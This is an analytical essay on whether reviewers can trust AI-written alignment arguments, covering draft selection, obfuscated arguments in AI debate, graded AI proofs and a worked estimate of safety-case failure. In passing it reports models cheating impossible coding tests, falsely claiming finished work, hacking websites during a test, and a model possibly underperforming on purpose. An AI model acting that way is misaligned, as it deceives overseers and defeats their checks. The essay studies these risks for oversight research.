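### Feedback, and errors a careful reader can see

Both sides agree that people can check some kinds of work well, but they disagree about whether alignment research is one of them. The answer depends largely on how quickly mistakes in the research show up in practice. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a model's score on a test. In "normal science", experiments or mathematics can settle disputes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue,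 and they have a weak record of reaching agreement.

Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science. For example, an experiment can show whether a new training method makes the office assistant lie less often in tests, and AI could run thousands of such experiments. He is fairly optimistic about automating that work, and wants to use it to improve the methods for checking conceptual research. But he accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgment of risk.

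Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic. Physicists believed for decades in an invisible medium that carried light, and gave up the idea after experiments contradicted it. But alignment researchers can't safely run their most important experiment, which is to give a powerful model a real chance to do serious harm and see whether it does. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much those reveal. If they judge wrongly, the company may release a dangerous model before anyone notices the mistake. A reader's reply to Carlsmith's essay, on the page *Can we safely automate alignment research*, adds that people who work on making AI more capable can fall back on objective measures such as revenue, and can try again after a failure.

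Carlsmith's optimism seems justified for the ordinary lies that daily use of the office assistant would expose. The pessimists have the stronger case about rare disasters and much more capable models, because the first clear feedback might be the disaster itself.

The other disagreement is about whether careful readers can see the errors at all. Christiano asked for examples of software flaws that people find hard to confirm even after someone points them out. He had looked at entries in a contest for harmful code that looks innocent, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks quickly once they knew where to look. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. He cited juries, whose unreliable verdicts suggest ordinary people often can't tell when one lawyer has exposed a mistake in the other's case.

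Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take 10 or 100 hours to confirm, in fields where the correct answer eventually becomes known. In computer security, for instance, someone can settle a dispute about a vulnerability by exploiting it. Looking for such flaws would be a good test of the general principle, but it would provide less evidence about alignment, where a successful attack can settle only narrow claims, such as the one about which files the assistant can open.

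### What happens when only convincing drafts survive

A model can write many versions of an argument, and people will keep the ones that convince them. Suppose that, of 1,000 drafts, 100 are sound, 800 have obvious flaws that reviewers catch 99% of the time, and 100 have subtle flaws that reviewers catch 20% of the time. The reviewers would catch 90% of the flawed drafts. But they would approve 8 drafts with obvious flaws and 80 with subtle ones, along with the 100 sound drafts, so nearly half of the approved drafts would be flawed.

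Now suppose the company trains the model on the approved drafts, and its next 1,000 drafts have the same mix as those.

| | First 1,000 drafts | Next 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 100 | 532 |
| Obvious flaw | 800 | 43 |
| Subtle flaw | 100 | 425 |
| Approved by reviewers | 188 | 872 |
| Flawed drafts that reviewers catch | 90% | 27% |
| Approved drafts that are flawed | 47% | 39% |

More than half of the model's drafts are now sound, but the model has improved much less than the rise in the approval rate from 19% to 87% suggests. The reviewers are as careful as before, but they now catch only 27% of the flawed drafts because most of the flaws they could detect have disappeared. If the company had measured its reviewers on the first batch and assumed that they still caught 90% of flawed drafts, it would greatly overestimate how much assurance their approval gives.

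In a reply to Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one critic objected that a search for strategies that look promising to a reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. Bowkis and colleagues note that human research contains errors too, but they expect AI research to be more thoroughly optimised for approval. They also expect AI to make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for, because no human colleague would make them. For example, a model might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.

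Selection is most harmful when the conclusion is false. If the office assistant is dishonest, every draft arguing that it is honest is flawed. Even if reviewers catch 99% of flawed drafts, there is a 63% chance that they would approve at least one of 100, assuming their errors are independent. A company should therefore say how many drafts its model wrote and how many the reviewers rejected. It could also save one group of reviewers for the final version, and never use their verdicts to train the model or choose between drafts.

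Asking for many separate arguments doesn't solve the problem if they share a premise. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers on the next model's safety that all assume the same theory of how models behave. Copies of one model are especially likely to share such an assumption because they have the same training.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate between two AI systems is meant to help here, because one has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. But a dishonest debater can make an argument whose flaw neither side can find, which researchers call an *obfuscated argument*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to explain this.

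A quick test can show that the product of two enormous primes isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these ten claims must be false, but the opponent has to choose one range to challenge and has no idea which. If it chooses a range without a factor, the dishonest debater is right about that range and wins.

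Unlike in the case Christiano asked about, nobody here can name a factor, though a human judge could easily confirm the flaw if somebody did. Obfuscated arguments have also appeared in practice, in debate experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. In *prover–estimator debate*, the prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability for each one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one directly. The prover earns points in proportion to the size of each error it identifies in the estimates.

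In the example with ten ranges, the estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while giving no chance that all ten are true. The prover picks one, which is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten smaller ranges in the next round, the estimate is off by about 1 point. A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can therefore gain very little by hiding it.

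The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of rounds after the opening one, and let ρ measure how sensitive the argument is to doubts about its subclaims. An honest prover with a suitable argument can expect to earn at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

on nearly all questions. Against any prover, honest or not, some estimator can keep average earnings down to

p/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where p is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator does more computation. A prover who often gives wrong answers therefore earns less than an honest one could. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but not hopelessly more.

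The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- People judge the smallest claims correctly, and those claims together settle the question.
- The honest prover knows the answer to every subclaim it uses.
- The argument is *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a chance of at most ρε.
- Training brings both systems to an equilibrium of the game, in which neither could gain much by playing differently.

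An argument with four subclaims that must all be true has ρ = 4, so a 1% doubt about each allows at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion. Arguments that depend on very precise probabilities aren't stable, and a prover who uses one will lose even if the argument is correct. The method therefore rejects some good arguments to avoid accepting bad ones. It also works only when each claim splits into a few parts, because the bound on the estimator's work grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, which gives a factor of 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

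The first and last assumptions are the hardest to satisfy for an alignment argument. A debate might well end on the small claim that the honesty tests resemble deployment, and human judges could easily get that wrong. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing debate methods don't handle evidence whose uncertainties are connected, as they are in the ten papers. A company would also have to show that its training had reached the equilibrium, which the debate-based safety case treats as a separate claim. Even honest answers may not be enough, since *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes how honest debaters could disclose information they shouldn't.

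An earlier preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities, which introduced an error into its main theorem. Lijie Chen, who also found Scott Aaronson's mistake about averages, worked with Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun to find and fix the error. The corrected version is dated July 2026, about a year after the first. Even leading researchers in the field made this error in an exact mathematical argument, which should have been much easier to check than a full safety case.

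### AI-written proofs that experts graded

Nobody has a record of AI-written alignment arguments that later proved right or wrong, but mathematicians have graded many AI-written proofs. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an AI research agent called Aletheia on 700 problems that an online database of Paul Erdős's questions listed as open. Aletheia's built-in checker passed 212 answers as potentially correct. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that human mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them.

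| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the problem Erdős intended | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and on target | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two-thirds of the answers were wrong even after the AI had checked them, and most of the correct ones didn't address the intended problem. Often the agent had interpreted the problem in a way that made it trivial. In at least one case Erdős had misstated the problem, which the team learned only from outside experts. An AI that writes a safety case could similarly prove that the office assistant is "honest" under a definition that doesn't matter to users.

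Correctness was also partly a matter of judgment. Five mathematicians graded a proof that appealed to "standard comparison theorems" without giving details. Four accepted it and one did not, even after discussion. Formal proofs would have avoided that dispute. In the online thread *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (2026), team member Kevin Barreto wrote that he had pushed for formal proofs, but his colleagues objected to the effort of checking the formal statements.

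AI systems became much more reliable during 2026. In February, experts tested them on First Proof, a set of ten research questions with unpublished answers. Liu reports that OpenAI's model solved about five and Aletheia six. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that for at least seven of the ten questions in a second set, at least one system's answer received a passing grade. The system described in *QED* (2026) accepted only 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts who reviewed those 17 accepted them all. With only 17 proofs reviewed, the true failure rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as 16%, but the system's strict checking clearly did much better than Aletheia's had a few months earlier.

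OpenAI's October release of 722 papers came from about 4,000 attempted problems, and about half of the papers were unverified at release. The Xena Project attributes the release's three retractions to a sign error. All three were among the roughly 430 papers without Lean code, so the retraction rate in that group is about 0.7%. The three retractions may stem from a single mistake, since Liu notes that the 722 papers fall into 372 families of related results.

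Nie, Ye and colleagues report that OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 papers it examined and that experts confirmed them, so the true share of papers with mistakes must be far higher than 0.7%. But the 11 papers could be repaired, whereas most of Aletheia's answers in December were fundamentally flawed. These results come from different problems and different ways of choosing what to publish, so they don't give a yearly rate of improvement. They suggest that the typical flaw has changed from a proof that fails outright to a mistake that an expert can fix.

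Models now write proofs faster than experts can read them. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), was troubled that people considered OpenAI's problems solved on the day of release, before mathematicians could check the solutions. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) compares two earlier OpenAI announcements. Leading mathematicians checked and explained the unit-distance disproof announced in May. When people disagreed about a result from August, some settled it by asking language models which side was right.

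A model's approval of its own work is hard to interpret. Jenne and colleagues gave OpenAI models 200 randomly chosen conjectures, and the models proposed proofs or counterexamples for 125. A fresh copy of the same model then reviewed each proposal. It approved 80 to 85% of the proposals from the two weaker models and all of those from the strongest. Without expert grading, nobody can tell whether the strongest model's proposals were all correct or the reviewing copy missed errors in them.

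Flawed arguments would be hard for reviewers to find even if the AI were very reliable. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines an AI that writes 100 papers, of which 99 are correct. A mathematician would have to read all 100 to find the flawed one, and might still miss it. A 1% error rate would be excellent for most mathematics, but in a safety case one flawed argument could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

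### Honest mistakes and persuasive ones

A sign error in a proof is probably an honest mistake, unrelated to who will read it, and a reader who checks the line has a fair chance of catching the error. Detection rates for planted errors and for errors in earlier papers are a reasonable guide to how often experts will catch such mistakes, and better models should make fewer of them.

Persuasive mistakes come from training or selection that rewards whatever reviewers approve. Some current behaviour looks like this. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests that gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29% of samples that it had finished. People can still catch most such behaviour fairly easily, but a model that learned which false reports people believe would be harder to catch.

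Old detection rates overstate how often reviewers catch persuasive mistakes. Suppose a fifth of arguments are flawed and reviewers never reject a sound one. An approved argument then has a 2.4% chance of being flawed if reviewers catch 90% of the flawed ones, as in the first batch of drafts, and a 15% chance if they catch 27%, as in the second. Someone who knows only that the model is now more reliable can't tell which figure to use, because the same training could make flaws rarer and the remaining ones harder to see.

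It therefore matters how the argument was produced. Carlsmith gives the example of a manager who can catch an employee's accidental bugs but not ones the employee has deliberately hidden. The manager can still trust the code if there is good evidence that the employee isn't hiding any. He also describes a detective who believes an alibi because it is detailed and consistent. That is reasonable if the suspect couldn't invent such a story, but a superintelligent suspect could. For the same reason, a polished 300-page safety case is weaker evidence of careful thought when a model wrote it than when a team of engineers did.

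Reviewers can measure how well they resist persuasive errors if someone else knows the right answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that specialists can answer but the reviewers can't, and having one group of people prompt a model to hide errors in research while another group looks for them. A company could also train a version of its office assistant to lie about what is in users' files, then have a model write the best possible argument that this version is honest. If reviewers approved many such arguments, their approval of the argument for the real assistant would give little assurance. If they rejected nearly all of them, that would be good evidence that they can detect false arguments written on request, though a model secretly working against the company might not try its hardest in the test.

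## An estimate for an approved alignment argument

Until someone runs such tests on the people who review real safety cases, anyone making an estimate for an approved alignment argument has to borrow or guess most of the numbers. The calculation below is only an illustration. It concerns an argument that passed ordinary expert review and that a panel then examined much more thoroughly and approved.

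The best starting point is George Bergman's set of reviews, in which 11 of 84 mathematics papers, or 13%, had an incorrect result. Referees had already approved those papers, so the 13% should not be reduced again for refereeing. Adjusting it on the assumption that referees catch 30% of errors, as in the medical experiments, would give 9.5% but count the referees' work twice. Lamport adds that two of the 84 papers only corrected errors from Bergman's earlier reviews and should not have counted. Without them the share is 13.4%, which makes no practical difference.

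The calculation uses the 13% of papers with a false result rather than the 33% with any error, because a better proof can fix an error only if the result is true.

### The calculation in four steps

1. After ordinary review, there is a 13% chance that the argument's conclusion does not follow from its premises.
2. The panel catches 90% of such arguments and never rejects a good one. Out of 1,000 arguments, it wrongly approves 13 of the 130 bad ones and approves all 870 good ones. The chance that an approved argument is bad is 13 in 883, or about 1.5%.
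3. There is also a 10% chance, independent of the first, that some premise is false of the real system. The argument works only if the reasoning and the premises both hold, which has a probability of 0.985 × 0.9, or about 0.89. So it fails about 11% of the time.
4. A machine then checks the reasoning perfectly, from a faithful formal statement. This removes the 1.5%, but the argument still fails 10% of the time.

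The 11% matches the figure from the earlier toy example only by coincidence, since the inputs are different.

Once people have checked the reasoning well, the chance of a false premise limits how low the total chance of failure can go. If the panel missed only 1% of bad inferences instead of 10%, the total would fall from 11.3% to 10.1%. If the company instead cut the chance of a false premise from 10% to 1%, the total would fall to 2.5%. The assumption of independence hardly matters, because the total is between 10% and 11.5% however the two kinds of failure are related.

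The 11% is the chance that the argument fails to support its conclusion, not the chance that the conclusion is false. For example, METR found Anthropic's argument about automated research inadequate but accepted its conclusion.

### Better and worse cases

In the table's favourable case, the argument is simple and the company has tested its premises directly. In the unfavourable case, the panel members share a blind spot, and the company chose the most convincing of many drafts written by an AI model. The panel then catches only half of the flaws outside its blind spot, because the company has already rejected the drafts with easily visible flaws.

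| | Favourable | Central | Unfavourable | Basis of the central figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion does not follow, after ordinary review | 7% | 13% | 33% | Measured in mathematics, borrowed for AI |
| Share of those flaws in the panel's blind spot | 0% | 0% | 30% | Guess |
| Share of the other flaws that the panel catches | 95% | 90% | 50% | Guess |
| Conclusion does not follow, after the panel approves | 0.4% | 1.5% | 25% | Calculated |
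| A premise is false of the real system | 2% | 10% | 30% | Guess |
| The argument fails | 2.4% | 11% | 47% | Calculated |
| The argument fails despite a perfect machine check | 2% | 10% | 30% | Calculated |

The 7% is the lower end of the margin of error around Bergman's 13%, and the 33% is based on every paper in which Bergman found an error. Machine checking helps most in the unfavourable case, where it lowers the chance of failure by 17 percentage points because the human review of the reasoning was poor, and it adds very little when that review was already good.

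The measured input, 13%, affects the result least. Its margin of error runs from about 7% to 22%, but moving from one end to the other changes the central result only from 10.7% to 12.5%. A bigger doubt is whether algebra papers are a good model for alignment arguments, and the margin of error doesn't account for that.

The panel's 90% catch rate is higher than the best overall rate in the experiments with planted errors, which was 81%. The flaws that reach the panel were also missed in an earlier review, so they are probably harder to find than average. If the panel caught only half of them, the argument would fail 16% of the time.

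### Is a 10% premise gap too pessimistic?

The result depends mostly on the 10%, which is a guess. A figure this high is plausible even for an argument that experts have approved, because safety cases have many premises. If an argument has seven premises, each with an independent 1.5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 10%.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) did a similar calculation in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* for one fragment of a safety case. The fragment's claim is that a company would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. For the whole fragment to reach 95%, each of its seven components would need a probability of about 99.3%, which Barrett and colleagues thought would be extremely difficult to achieve for any of them.

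Companies have also been wrong about basic facts of their own training. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes further problems at Anthropic that came to light after METR's 2025 question about training pressure on a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT). In about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error let the system that assigns rewards see this reasoning. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in a much smaller number of episodes for Opus 4.6.

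OpenAI made a similar mistake in training some of its recent models. According to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, also from Redwood Research, the company found the mistake only after building an automatic scanner and running it on past training. Zvi writes that in one of Anthropic's tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic learned of this later, when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

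These cases show that a premise such as "the reward system never saw the reasoning" or "the test environment was sealed" can be false without its authors knowing. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the premises that turned out to be true. The 8% is a share of training episodes, so its closeness to the 10% in the calculation is a coincidence. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on the written reasoning, so the error about the reward system did not invalidate the report's main argument.

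### How much assurance does a decision need?

AI companies rarely say how much risk they would accept. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that the field's thresholds are mostly qualitative or based on what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. Anthropic judged the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", which could mean one in a hundred or one in a million.

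Engineers and scientists have put numbers on acceptable risk. According to *upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk*, an online collection of official limits, the US limits for a nuclear reactor are 1 in 10,000 per year for damage to the core and 1 in 100,000 per year for a large release of radioactivity. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* says the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a 3 in a million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. With the world population of 1945, that is about 7,000 expected deaths. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), puts the acceptable chance of human extinction between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

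These are limits on the chance of a disaster, whereas the 11% is the chance that an argument fails. Comparing them requires the chance of a disaster if the argument fails. The table shows how low that chance would have to be to meet each limit, assuming that there is no risk if the argument holds and that the company uses the system for one year.

| Limit | Favourable case | Central case | Unfavourable case |
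|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (reactor core damage) | 1 in 240 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 (large radioactive release) | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 3 in a million (Compton) | 1 in 7,900 | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 1 in 100 million (Russell's looser limit) | 1 in 2.4 million | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 47 million |

For an office assistant that can reach only its own folder, 1 in 1,100 is believable, because even an assistant that lied regularly would have few ways to cause anything as bad as a reactor accident. For a model that writes much of a company's code and helps to train its successor, even a claim of 1 in 240 would need strong separate evidence. Expert approval can't supply that evidence, since the table covers cases where the approved argument is wrong.

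*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of 1,321 AI researchers who were asked in 2023 how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. These figures are only a very rough guide to what researchers might say about powerful systems. If they were the chances of disaster after a failed argument, the overall risk in the central case would be 0.6% using the median or 1.8% using the mean. The survey figures are probably too high for any single model because they cover all future AI. But they also include futures in which the safety arguments hold, which makes them too low for a case where the argument has failed.

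Many people would reject a risk of that size. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, and 94% wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.

Aviation's best-known limit comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which requires the average probability of each catastrophic failure condition to be on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. At exactly that rate, an aircraft that flew nonstop for a year would have about a 1 in 114,000 chance of that particular failure.

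But the FAA's one-in-a-billion figure holds only if the manufacturer's analysis is right, and nobody claims that only one aircraft safety analysis in a billion contains a mistake. Aviation can rely on the figure partly because airlines keep testing it by flying the planes. Noetel puts the actual risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, which includes the effect of any mistakes in the analyses. A new AI model has no record of use against which to check its alignment argument.

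The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and this rule is easier to apply to AI than the number is. In the central case, one false premise is enough to defeat the argument. Under the FAA's rule, a company would have to show that another safeguard, such as strict limits on access, would still prevent disaster if the premise it trusts most were false.

All of these limits can be disputed. Russell started from one in ten million per year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, which is a thousand times stricter than the US limit for core damage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that limits in other industries for accidents killing 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Still, the central case does not meet even the loosest limit unless disaster would be very unlikely anyway.

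### Are these numbers spurious?

Safety engineers have good reasons to distrust calculations like this one. Barrett and colleagues tried two ways of combining made-up but plausible probabilities for their fragment about cyberattacks, with 60%, 90% and 80% for its three main claims. Multiplying all the components gave 20% confidence in the fragment, while adding up the doubts gave zero. With both methods, every extra claim that carries any doubt lowers the total, even if the author added it to make the argument more careful. Barrett and colleagues report that the inventors of the method advise caution with absolute figures and recommend it mainly for less critical systems.

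The objection is right if the 11% is treated as a measurement. The three cases run from 2.4% to 47%, and someone could defend inputs that give an estimate outside that range. A regulator who approved arguments at 9% and rejected them at 11% would be basing decisions on noise. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk estimates inform decisions about AI rather than determine them. The FAA has far better data, but it also says that a quantitative analysis alone is generally not enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable, and it asks manufacturers to justify their assumptions.

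But the calculation supports two conclusions that do not depend on the exact inputs. In all three cases, most of the failures that remain after the panel's review come from false premises or would survive a perfect check of the reasoning. Even in the favourable case, approval alone falls short of a one-in-a-million standard by a factor of more than 20,000. To overturn this second conclusion, a critic would have to defend a premise gap of about one in a million, a much bolder claim than 10%.

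Estimates given in words have the same problem. Zvi notes that the claims in Anthropic's August report implied a "very low" risk, but the company rated the risk "low" to allow for extra uncertainty. This is the same correction as adding a chance that the argument is wrong. But because the correction was made in words, readers can't see how large it was or argue that it should have been larger.

Barrett and colleagues propose having a panel of language models supply the estimates to make them more reproducible, and they ran their panel ten times to see how much the answers varied. Agreement between runs would show that the method is stable, but the models could all share the same mistake. Checking the estimates against outcomes would be a better test. Ord and colleagues suggest looking at the smaller, more frequent accidents that a risk estimate also predicts. A company could similarly check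 premises from its safety cases. If each has a 1.5% chance of being false, the company should find about three false ones in a careful check of 200. If it found 20, the 10% in the calculation would be far too low.

### Does a heavily examined argument deserve better odds?

A safety case that paid critics have spent months reviewing should have a lower chance of faulty reasoning than the 13% assumed for an ordinary mathematics paper, and the calculation already allows for this. If three panels each independently caught 90% of bad inferences, the chance that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises would fall to about 0.015%. The argument would still fail 10% of the time, because none of that work tested the premises.

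Suppose the extra scrutiny also includes experiments and inspections that catch 90% of false premises. The chance of a false premise then falls from 10% to 1.1%, and with the single panel from the central case, the argument fails about 2.6% of the time. An argument that has passed all this deserves much better odds than the average paper. But the company would have to catch 99.9% of false premises to reduce the chance of one remaining to one in 10,000.

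Outsiders who want to find a problem are more likely to do this work than a company that wants to release its product. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

Heavy examination should therefore improve the odds only to the extent that it checked the facts the argument depends on, and checking them can take little work. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the training error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, and that inspecting 100 random samples of the reward system's inputs would probably have been enough. If 8% of samples were faulty, a batch of 100 would almost certainly include at least one faulty sample. The smaller error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than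 0.01% of samples, so a check of 100 would have missed it at least 99% of the time. Reviewers would have to inspect about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that rare.
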